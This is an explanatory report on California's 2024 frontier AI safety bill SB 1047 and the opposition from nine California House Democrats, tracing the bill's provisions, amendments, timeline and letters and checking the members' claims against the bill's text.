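# Congressional Democrats' Opposition to California's SB 1047

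## The bill, the calendar and the federal politicians involved

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the state Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. In the weeks before the final votes, nine California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who had no vote on the bill, came out against it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement, and the other eight signed a joint letter asking Newsom to veto the bill.

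### What the bill required

Most of the duties fell on developers of "covered models". The version sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who further trained (fine-tuned) a covered model also counted as a developer if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two computing thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. In its June analysis of an earlier version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

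The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The model had to cause or "materially enable" any of these harms, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere was excluded.

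Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol set out how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and give the attorney general the full version on request.

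The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. In the enrolled text (the final version, as both houses passed it), this meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The requirement therefore did not cover copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, since the developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters for others to run and modify and does not control those copies.

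Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. After release, the developer had to conduct an annual review, produce an annual compliance statement signed by a senior officer, undergo an annual audit by an outside firm starting in 2026, and report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

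The bill gave enforcement to the attorney general, who could sue for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

The bill would have protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state, and required developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill would also have created a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, housed within the University of California if possible. The CalCompute provisions would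 have taken effect only once the state budget included money for them.

Several clauses tied the bill to federal policy. The bill required developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risk, and required the state's guidance to be consistent with NIST's. It also did not apply where federal law preempted, or displaced, state law on the same matter.

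### The August amendments

Much of this was new in August. Wiener agreed to a package of changes in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August, after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had an interest in presenting them favorably. His list can be checked against the California Legislature's official texts. The table compares the text of 3 July 2024, the latest published version until 19 August, with the enrolled text.

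| Matter | Text of 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | The safety plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | The developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | No division; its main tasks pass to the Government Operations Agency; the board grows to nine members |
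| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance; no perjury clause |
| Penalties based on computing cost | For any violation from 2026 | Only for a violation that causes harm or an imminent risk |
| Court orders | Only where a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk; shutdown and deletion named as remedies | No such condition in the bill; shutdown and deletion no longer named |
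| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations, no cost threshold | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Shutdown | Covers "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Covers only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The amended bill includes all the best-known changes: the softer legal standard, the removal of the division and the perjury clause, the narrower penalties and the $10 million threshold. Two of these changes were less sweeping than a headline would suggest. The division was gone, but the Board of Frontier Models, also a new body, survived and grew, and the agency's regulations needed its approval. The Los Angeles Times (2024) report that the plan for a new government entity was no longer in the works was therefore right only about the division.

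The enrolled bill reversed the rules for lawsuits brought before any harm. Under the July version, a developer could owe a penalty for a violation that hurt nobody, but a court could order it to stop only after harm or when the risk was imminent. The enrolled text applied that condition to penalties instead of court orders. Calvin defended removing it from court orders on the ground that California law already limits injunctions to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If so, the practical difference may be small. The change narrowed only the penalties available before harm, and the attorney general could still go to court early.

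Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that the earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", probably demanded more of developers than "reasonable care", but that courts had centuries of precedent for the latter. The change likely made the duty less rigorous but more predictable. The enrolled text also listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how its safety plan compared with those for similarly powerful models.

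Some changes made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and developers had to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports instead of sending the plans only to a regulator. Neither the earlier audit date nor the new wording on shutdown appears in Calvin's overview. The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August, so either change could have come from that later round. The June committee analysis had already described the shutdown requirement as limited to models that developers "themselves control", which suggests that the new wording clarified the policy more than it changed it.

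### From outline to veto

FastDemocracy's log of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists the date of each formal step from introduction onwards. The chronology below combines those dates with the 2023 outline and the moves by federal politicians.

- 13 September 2023: Wiener publishes an outline of the legislation as SB 294, a statement of intent without working provisions.
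- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May: The state Senate passes it.
- 18 June and 2 July: Two Assembly committees, on privacy and consumer protection and on the judiciary, approve it with amendments.
- 7 August: The Assembly Appropriations Committee puts it on the suspense file, where bills with a cost to the state wait for a decision.
- 15 August: The committee approves it with Wiener's amendments. Eight House Democrats send Newsom the joint letter.
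- 16 August: Pelosi issues her statement.
- 19 August: The amended text goes into print. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, write to the Assembly Speaker, Robert Rivas, to oppose it (the Rivas letter).
- 22 August: The Assembly amends the bill again.
- 28 August: The Assembly passes it.
- 29 August: The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes.
- 9 September: The bill reaches Newsom.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes it.

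Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) noted that the Legislature had to pass the bill by 31 August or lose it, which is why so much happened in mid-August. Because events came so close together, the official text in print on the day of the joint letter was still the July version, and anyone who wanted to judge the amendments had to rely on summaries until the 19th. The Rivas letter, by contrast, addressed the amended bill.

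US representatives cannot vote in Sacramento, hold a state bill in committee or delay its passage to the governor, so the nine could only try to persuade, in private or in public. Congress as a whole can preempt a state law by passing a federal one, but as of 2024 it had passed none on the safety of the most powerful AI models.

Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. If he did neither, it would become law without his signature. Opponents therefore needed him to veto a bill that legislators of his own party had written and passed.

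### The nine House Democrats

Republicans controlled the House in 2024, so none of the nine chaired a committee. Lofgren was the Ranking Member (the senior member of the minority party) on the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NIST.

| Member | District | Committees and posts that bear on AI or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi | 11th, San Francisco | No committee seat; former Speaker |
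| Zoe Lofgren | 18th, San Jose and the Salinas Valley | Science, Space, and Technology (Ranking Member); Judiciary |
| Anna Eshoo | 16th, Palo Alto and nearby Silicon Valley | Energy and Commerce; House task force on AI |
| Ro Khanna | 17th, Santa Clara, Sunnyvale and Fremont | Armed Services; Oversight and Accountability |
| Scott Peters | 50th, San Diego | Energy and Commerce |
| Tony Cárdenas | 29th, San Fernando Valley | Energy and Commerce |
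| Ami Bera | 6th, Sacramento suburbs | Intelligence; House task force on AI |
| Nanette Barragán | 44th, Los Angeles harbor area | Energy and Commerce |
| Lou Correa | 46th, Anaheim and Santa Ana | Judiciary; Homeland Security |

Only four of the nine members represented San Francisco and Silicon Valley, where most of the companies with a direct stake had their offices. The other five represented districts in and around Sacramento, Los Angeles, Orange County and San Diego. More of the members were connected to the subject through their committees than through their districts. Four sat on Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection and much of the law on the internet and data, and Lofgren and Correa sat on Judiciary.

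California then had 52 seats in the House, and Democrats held 40 of them. Eight of those Democrats, or 20 percent, signed the joint letter, and including Pelosi raises the share to 22.5 percent. This sizeable minority included a former Speaker and the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, but it did not represent the position of the whole delegation. The other members did not necessarily support the bill, since they had no need to take a public position on a state measure.

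## What the letters and statements said

Lofgren was the first of the nine to object in writing, in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024. She led the joint letter a week later, and she and Eshoo sent the final letter to Speaker Rivas (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Khanna and Pelosi issued their own statements, and Pelosi discussed the bill again on the radio after the Assembly passed it.

| Date | Author | Addressee | Request |
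|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Lofgren | Wiener | Set the bill aside for further study |
| 13 August | Khanna | The public | None; he objects to the bill as written |
| 15 August | Eight House Democrats | Newsom | Veto the bill if it passes |
| 16 August | Pelosi | The public | None; she declares her opposition |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Rivas, with a copy to Newsom | The Legislature should not approve the amended bill |
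| 29 August | Pelosi, on KQED radio | Listeners | None; she repeats her criticism |
| 29 September | Lofgren and Pelosi, separately | The public | None; both praise the veto |

Only the joint letter asked for a veto. The word "veto" does not appear in Lofgren's letter to Wiener, the August statements by Khanna and Pelosi, or the Rivas letter, though Pelosi pointed her readers to the joint letter.

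### Before the amendments

In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely gave the Legislature her views on state bills. She had not expected SB 1047 to move quickly, but once it did, she felt obliged to comment as Ranking Member of the committee with jurisdiction over AI.

The bill would make developers test their models for critical harm, and Lofgren first objected that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations for such tests were badly underdeveloped. She wrote that firms would have to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist, and that the bill based its liability provisions on this guidance.

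She also argued that the bill was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential dangers and neglected misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, to support her claim that little scientific evidence linked advanced models to mass casualties.

Lofgren's longest argument concerned open-weight models. She argued that small companies had access to advanced models only because bigger companies had released them, and that developers would stop releasing models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. She acknowledged that dangerous capabilities might justify such a precaution, but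 she thought the current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, which had advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being.

Lofgren's last worry was that companies would incorporate outside California or keep their models out of the state. Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe, a decision she blamed on Europe's precautionary rules.

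Lofgren supported two parts of the bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but she urged the Legislature to set the whole bill aside for study. This was milder than asking for a veto, but with the end-of-session deadline so close, it would have had much the same effect. Wiener replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and public safety complemented each other and that he disagreed with several of her claims.

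Khanna published his statement two days later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, cited both his statement and Lofgren's letter when it wrote to Newsom about the bill. Although the Chamber cited him, Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation and said he appreciated the intention behind SB 1047. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted his complaint that the bill "as currently written" would be ineffective, punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, and hurt California's spirit of innovation. He did not name any clause that would have these effects.

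Khanna did offer an alternative, which Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduced: clear labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy law to make misinformation harder to spread and target, and antitrust rules to reduce people's dependence on one or two platforms for information. None of these measures deals with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, so his alternative reflected different priorities from Wiener's. His words "as currently written" left room for an amended bill. Two days later, he signed the request for a veto.

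In their joint letter of 15 August, the members turned from the Legislature to the governor. They encouraged Newsom to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Assembly voted almost two weeks later. The signers called it "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on state legislation, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that GovTech republished. The Chronicle named only four signers and described the group as members of the House Science Committee. Lofgren and Eshoo later listed all eight signers in a footnote to the Rivas letter. Of the eight, only Lofgren sat on that committee at the time, although Eshoo had once been a member.

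Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) described Lofgren as the group's leader and quoted several passages of the joint letter. Some of the wording closely follows her letter to Wiener. Like her letter, the joint letter said AI safety methods were in their "infancy", described the bill as skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks", and warned of "unnecessary risks" to California's economy. It also repeated her sentence about companies incorporating elsewhere almost word for word. The seven other signers were therefore endorsing an analysis Lofgren had already made. Their signatures are good evidence of support for her position within the delegation, but weak evidence that each had studied the bill independently.

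The eight also wrote that developers could not reasonably be expected to control everything users did with their products, and that trying to certify outcomes could undermine users' rights, including privacy. They proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the suggestion four days later.

The eight signers also kept some of Lofgren's support for parts of the bill. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a public reply from the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, which co-sponsored SB 1047, Gandhi noted that the signers supported CalCompute and used this against them. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to members who had requested it. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie said the group was asking them to lead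 on provisions they had supported in that request. Since the group was calling on Congress to pass whistleblower protections, the eight had probably endorsed those as well.

Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that the eight had written the joint letter before the Appropriations Committee approved the bill with Wiener's changes. Their reasons therefore concerned the unamended text. But the Assembly had yet to vote on the bill when they made their request, and neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Chronicle reported that they attached any condition about amendments.

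Wiener replied the same day that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks".

### After the amendments

Pelosi issued her statement on 16 August, the day after the committee approved the amendments, and did not mention them. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, she first described federal work on AI: President Biden's meetings with academic and business leaders, consultations in both chambers of Congress, and the House's bipartisan task force. She said Congress was still considering "if and what standards and guardrails" to legislate.

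Pelosi then said that "many of us in Congress" considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", a description that Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) and others reported. She wanted California to lead in AI in a way that protected consumers, data and intellectual property, and thought SB 1047 would do more harm than good to that effort.

Pelosi mostly referred readers to other people's reasons for opposing the bill. She cited Lofgren's letter to Wiener, the joint letter and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized the bill in *Fortune* on 6 August. All three criticisms came before the committee approved the amendments. Pelosi did not criticize any particular duty in the bill or endorse any of its provisions. Her contribution was her standing as a former Speaker from San Francisco, the city Wiener represented.

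Gandhi replied to all nine members the following week. He asked them to withdraw their opposition if the Assembly passed the bill, and said that if they thought state action was inappropriate, they should write a federal law to preempt it.

Lofgren and Eshoo addressed the amendments in the Rivas letter of 19 August. They credited Wiener and the Assembly with adding "flexibility and clarity" and said Wiener had made great improvements, but still concluded that the Legislature should not approve the bill in its current form. They described the amendments as made "yesterday", although the committee had acted on 15 August, so they probably drafted at least that passage on the 16th, before the amended text was in print.

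They singled out only one amendment, the new public reporting duties, which they called a positive change that would make advanced AI systems and their true risks more transparent. Like Lofgren, they supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. They noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear, and they thought recent reporting about OpenAI had made the whistleblower protections more pressing.

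Lofgren and Eshoo addressed the rest of the amendments by attaching a memo that the Science Committee's minority staff had prepared for Lofgren. In the letter itself, they judged the changes insufficient but did not explain why the change to any particular clause fell short. They did not discuss the softer legal standard, the narrower penalties, or the removal of the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause. They told Rivas that their conclusion rested "in no small part" on consultations with the staff, who were mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts.

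Their case had nevertheless changed since 7 August. They dropped Lofgren's criticism of kill switches and her complaint that the bill relied on NIST guidance that did not exist. Lofgren and Eshoo now cited NIST's risk management framework as an achievement of federal policy. They kept the broader point that the science was immature, and added that researchers disagreed about the scope and definitions of AI safety. As an example, they cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, which they said had debunked claims that large models showed "emergent" abilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence".

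They again objected that the bill put speculative risks ahead of present ones, though their examples of present misuse were now scams and nonconsensual pornography. They were also still concerned about open-weight models, arguing that developers would have an incentive to keep their most capable models closed and that innovation built on open models would move to another jurisdiction. They said this would reduce transparency, and also competition, because small companies relied on open models to enter the market.

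Supporters of the bill often answered such warnings by pointing out that only a few large firms would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo saw that as a danger too, because those firms could influence the regulators and protect their own power. They also objected to leaving small firms out, and asked legislators to find ways for them to comply safely with the same requirements. That position partly conflicts with Khanna's complaint that the bill would punish small businesses by burdening them.

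Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the bill would do little to stop anyone from making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They said that if California restricted the release of a capable open-weight model, someone in another state could release it and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons.

They then argued that the subject belonged to Congress. They anticipated the charge of inconsistency, since both had defended California's privacy laws and its Clean Air Act exemptions from federal preemption. But they wrote that in some cases, including SB 1047, "the federal interest is substantial" and state legislatures should defer to federal efforts. Their two main reasons were that the United States led China in AI but could lose that lead if it damaged innovation, and that only the federal government could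 negotiate international agreements on a technology that crossed borders. They said the bill's approach would be "adverse to the national interest" even as amended.

To show that Congress was already active, Lofgren and Eshoo cited the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, federal research programs, NIST's framework and fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. These were substantial efforts to study and manage risk, but Congress had not yet written the rules that the two wanted California to defer to.

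Lofgren had not made this appeal for deference in her opening letter of 7 August, which cited her committee's jurisdiction only to explain why she was writing. Gandhi's reply to the joint letter suggests that its eight signatories had not pressed the point either, since he answered their claims on testing, open-weight models, the economy and present harms one by one but raised preemption himself. The argument became prominent only after Wiener had conceded several points. Lofgren and Eshoo may have wanted an objection that no amendment could meet, or they may equally have held the view all along and stated it once the bill looked likely to pass.

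Only two of the eight members, Lofgren and Eshoo, signed the Rivas letter. It is evidence of their views on the amended bill, but not of the views of Khanna, Peters, Cárdenas, Bera, Barragán or Correa.

### After passage and after the veto

The day after the Assembly passed the bill, Pelosi criticized it again on KQED's program *Forum*. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, she called California the birthplace of AI and said it had the technical knowledge, the entrepreneurship and the "responsibility to do the right thing". She said the bill "does not do the job" and repeated that it was well intentioned but poorly informed. She denied that electoral politics influenced her position.

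In the Rivas letter, Lofgren and Eshoo had told California to defer to Washington, while Pelosi said the state had a responsibility of its own, which it should meet with a better bill. By the end of that day only Newsom could stop the bill, but Pelosi did not ask him to veto it in the remarks KQED quoted.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and Lofgren and Pelosi both responded that day. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said she wanted any framework for AI risk to rest on empirical data and be "fit for purpose". She also believed the issue should be handled at the federal level, and said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Her original letter to Wiener had not included this federal argument, which she now made alongside the scientific one. The release listed the joint letter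 and the Rivas letter but not the original letter.

Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, gave another reason for Lofgren's preference, which was that federal action at home and abroad would make compliance easier for companies that designed and used AI. The committee Democrats' release does not include that reason, so it is the safer source for what she said that day.

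Pelosi thanked Newsom on X for recognizing a shared responsibility to help "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). "AI springs from California", she wrote. Lofgren had welcomed the veto as a step toward evidence-based federal rules, but the words Axios quoted from Pelosi did not mention Congress. Pelosi presented the veto as a decision in favor of smaller competitors, even though SB 1047's main duties fell on developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model.

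### Other federal politicians

Pelosi claimed to speak for "many of us in Congress," but it is hard to identify any beyond the nine Democrats. She named the two Californians who co-chaired the House task force on AI, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, but only as evidence that Congress was working on the subject, and she did not attribute an opinion of SB 1047 to either. Lieu did not sign the joint letter, although he was an obvious candidate as a California Democrat, and he appears to have taken no public position on the bill.

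Obernolte's role on the task force does not establish that he joined the campaign against SB 1047. Everyone who signed the two letters was a Democrat. Roll Call's account of the congressional opposition named no Republicans, but it was incomplete, since it also left out Pelosi. The letters and reports do not indicate that Alex Padilla or Laphonza Butler, California's US senators in 2024, took a position for or against the bill.

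The bill's supporters could cite little backing from Washington either. To support the bill, Gandhi cited the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and a poll of likely California voters, but no member of Congress.

Lieu discussed state AI laws more generally in December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), he did not oppose federal preemption in principle but wanted a reasonable national standard first. He said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". That reasoning would have counted against asking California to wait in 2024, when Congress had no such standard, but Lieu was speaking more than a year after the veto and about a different dispute.

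## Whether the members described the bill correctly

On 11 August, Wiener told Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some of her claims about the bill were "factually inaccurate". He also wrote that he had first heard of her concerns when her letter reached his staff, and he offered to discuss the bill with her at any time. Four days later, she and seven colleagues asked Newsom to veto it. The bill's text settles some of the disputes between Wiener and the members, but it can't settle those about risk or about what companies would do.

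Lofgren's first letter and the joint letter concerned the July text. The Rivas letter concerned the amended bill. The enrolled text is a close guide to that version, but it also includes the changes of 22 August, so it may differ in detail from the text Lofgren and Eshoo had.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Firms must follow NIST guidance that does not exist | Inaccurate about the duty; partly right about the state of the guidance |
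| Developers must build kill switches that would ruin products built on open-weight models | Inaccurate for copies that other people run |
| Original developers are liable for downstream misuse | Partly accurate: only for severe harm, and only if the developer failed in its own duties |
| The bill addresses hypothetical existential risks and neglects present ones | Accurate about the omissions, inaccurate about "existential"; the priority is a matter of judgement |
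| Companies would leave California or withhold models | A matter of judgement, though moving away would not have avoided the bill |
| Federal control of physical materials is the better defence against AI-aided weapons | A matter of judgement, and relevant to only some of the harms in the bill |

### Guidance from NIST

In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and NIST, and that this guidance did not yet exist. Under the California Legislature's July text, a developer only had to "consider applicable guidance" from NIST, the planned Frontier Model Division and other reputable standard-setters. A developer could not ignore the guidance altogether, but could study it and choose different tests without breaking this clause.

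Wiener focused on whether the guidance existed, pointing to a detailed July 2024 NIST draft on preventing the misuse of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). He conceded that NIST had not yet issued the final version. Gandhi objected both that the bill did not require adherence to the guidance and that NIST had published guidance in July, but he did not mention that the document was a draft. Lofgren was therefore wrong that the bill required adherence, but she had a point about the guidance, since it was not yet final.

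Lofgren also wrote that the bill based its liability provisions on this hypothetical guidance. But a developer's liability depended on whether it had met the duties in the bill, which centered on avoiding an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. She could have made a stronger objection about the Frontier Model Division, which the July text instructed to issue guidance and standards, including "more specific components of or requirements under" the developers' duties. Nobody could know in August 2024 what the division would ask for, because it did not exist. The August amendments removed it from the bill, and the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described the safety guidance that would replace the division's as voluntary.

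Her broader worry, that nobody yet had reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, was a valid objection to one clause in the July version. It required developers to name, before training began, specific tests and test results that would be enough to give reasonable assurance about the finished model. Calvin later explained that Wiener changed this because testing can be iterative and a developer might be unable to specify the tests in advance. The enrolled bill still required a testing procedure before training, but developers did not have to record the specific tests and results until before they used or released the model.

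Wiener thought immature science was a poor reason to wait, writing that legislators would never legislate if they held off until standards were completely clear. Gandhi added that many of the leading laboratories had already promised the White House that they would do such testing. Whether to impose a legal duty before methods are settled is a matter of judgement, but the claim about adherence was a plain misreading. By Gandhi's account, the eight signers repeated it in the joint letter after Wiener had replied to Lofgren.

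### The shutdown requirement

Lofgren wrote that developers would have to add kill switches that would let them "turn off the AI system at any time". She wrote this in a paragraph on open-weight models, where she was worried about entrepreneurs who built products on a model that someone else had trained. Her objection therefore depends on whether the bill required the original developer to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

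The July text stated the duty in one line. Before training a covered model, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The definition of "full shutdown" determined how far this went. It covered three things:

1. training, while it was still under way
2. the model itself, which the text called simply "a covered model"
3. derivatives of the model, but only those "controlled by a developer"

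The bill defined "derivative" broadly. The term included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy modified without fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and a copy combined with other software.

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight covered model and builds a legal research product on it. If the startup leaves the model unchanged, fine-tunes it below the bill's threshold or connects it to other software, its copy is a derivative. The startup runs that copy on its own servers, so the original developer does not control it, and item 3 does not apply. If the startup fine-tunes the model beyond the threshold, it becomes the developer of a new covered model and must be able to shut that model down. On this reading, the original developer never needs to be able to shut down the startup's product.

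Item 2 offers some support for Lofgren's reading. It did not mention control, so "a covered model" could mean the model wherever it was running. But item 3 dealt with copies, including unmodified ones, and limited the duty to those a developer controlled. That limit would have no effect if item 2 covered every copy. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect, and the narrower reading had already appeared in the Assembly's committee analysis in June.

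Wiener told Lofgren that her description was inaccurate and that developers had to be able to shut down only models in their possession. He was probably right about the effect, but the bill was not as "clear" on this point as he said. The California Legislature's enrolled text removed the ambiguity by specifying "A covered model controlled by a developer" in item 2. Gandhi described the requirement the same way Wiener did.

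The word "possession" also came from Wiener. The bill used "controlled", which neither version of the bill defined. A company that runs its model on rented servers controls the model without possessing the machines. Lawyers might have argued about harder cases, such as whether a developer still controlled a model that people had downloaded if the license let the developer withdraw permission to use it.

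Another clause did require a form of kill switch that could affect open-weight models, although neither Lofgren nor Wiener mentioned it. Companies that operated very large computing clusters had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The cloud company, not the model's original developer, would have controlled the shutdown, and the clause would not have applied to a startup that rented an ordinary amount of capacity.

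Lofgren was right that the bill required an off switch for models that developers ran on their own systems. Her prediction that no entrepreneur would build on such a system is hard to accept even for those models, because many businesses already build on hosted models that the host can turn off. The enrolled text also required a developer carrying out a shutdown to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

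### Liability for other people's misuse

Lofgren's claim about liability was closer to the bill's text. She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, and that developers would respond by stopping the release of open-weight models. Wiener did not answer this directly in his reply, although he noted that he had already amended the bill several times to address open-source developers' concerns.

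The July text did make developers responsible for some downstream harm. Critical harm included harm that a derivative model "caused or enabled", and the developer's safety plan had to provide reasonable assurance about derivatives as well as the original model. The developer also had to test for the effects of later modification, including the removal of safeguards. The bill voided contract clauses that shifted the developer's liability to the people who used the model.

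Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for misuse of its model only if the attorney general showed that it had failed to meet one of its duties, and those duties concerned only critical harm. The bill would not have made a developer liable for a user who ran a scam or made a fake intimate image. The July text also excluded harm from publicly accessible information, and harm from a combination of programs if the covered model had not materially contributed.

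The August amendments narrowed the developer's liability further. They changed "caused or enabled" to "caused or materially enabled" and excluded harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable in that case, but could be if access to the model had made a material difference.

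Gandhi answered the members with a different amendment. If another developer spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model, he wrote, that developer became responsible for safety in place of the original one. This helps the original developer only in the rare case that someone spends that much. Stripping the safeguards from a released model may take far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to plan for someone doing so.

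The enrolled text left some doubt about whether it covered such cheap modifications. Its definition of a fine-tuned derivative referred to computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this could leave out a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less, the case that most concerned both sides. The supporters' summary defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, so they probably did not intend the literal reading.

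Lofgren's prediction about open-weight models had a reasonable basis. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users, block some of them and fix safeguards that fail. After it releases the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others hold. The same duty of care is harder to meet with an open release, so some developers might have decided against one. Lofgren and Eshoo made the point more carefully in the Rivas letter, where they wrote about incentives to move to closed development.

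Her flat statement that developers would stop releasing open-weight models was much less well supported. The June committee analysis had found no known model above the bill's thresholds, so the bill did not cover the models small companies were using in 2024. Supporters also pointed out in their summary that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law. If so, the bill added enforcement and specific procedures to a liability that already partly existed. In R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), opponents outside Congress acknowledged that supporters had adopted the amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models.

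### Hypothetical and present risks

Lofgren was right that the bill's safety duties did not address the five present dangers she had listed, including misinformation and lost jobs. Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not address immediate risks such as deepfakes and misinformation, as the signers had said.

The word "existential" was inaccurate. An existential risk usually means a threat of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, and a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage falls far short of that. Wiener wrote that the harms in the bill were catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". His examples were the creation of new pathogens and attacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system.

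He also disputed that a bill on severe risks meant neglecting other risks. Congress often combines proposals on one subject in a single package, he explained, while California's legislators usually consider them one at a time. The session had begun with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still moving. He listed nine of them, which dealt with deepfakes, election deception, the labeling of AI-generated content and automated decisions about people. The list is a good answer on three of the five dangers Lofgren raised, but none of the nine bills concerned the other two, the environment and lost jobs.

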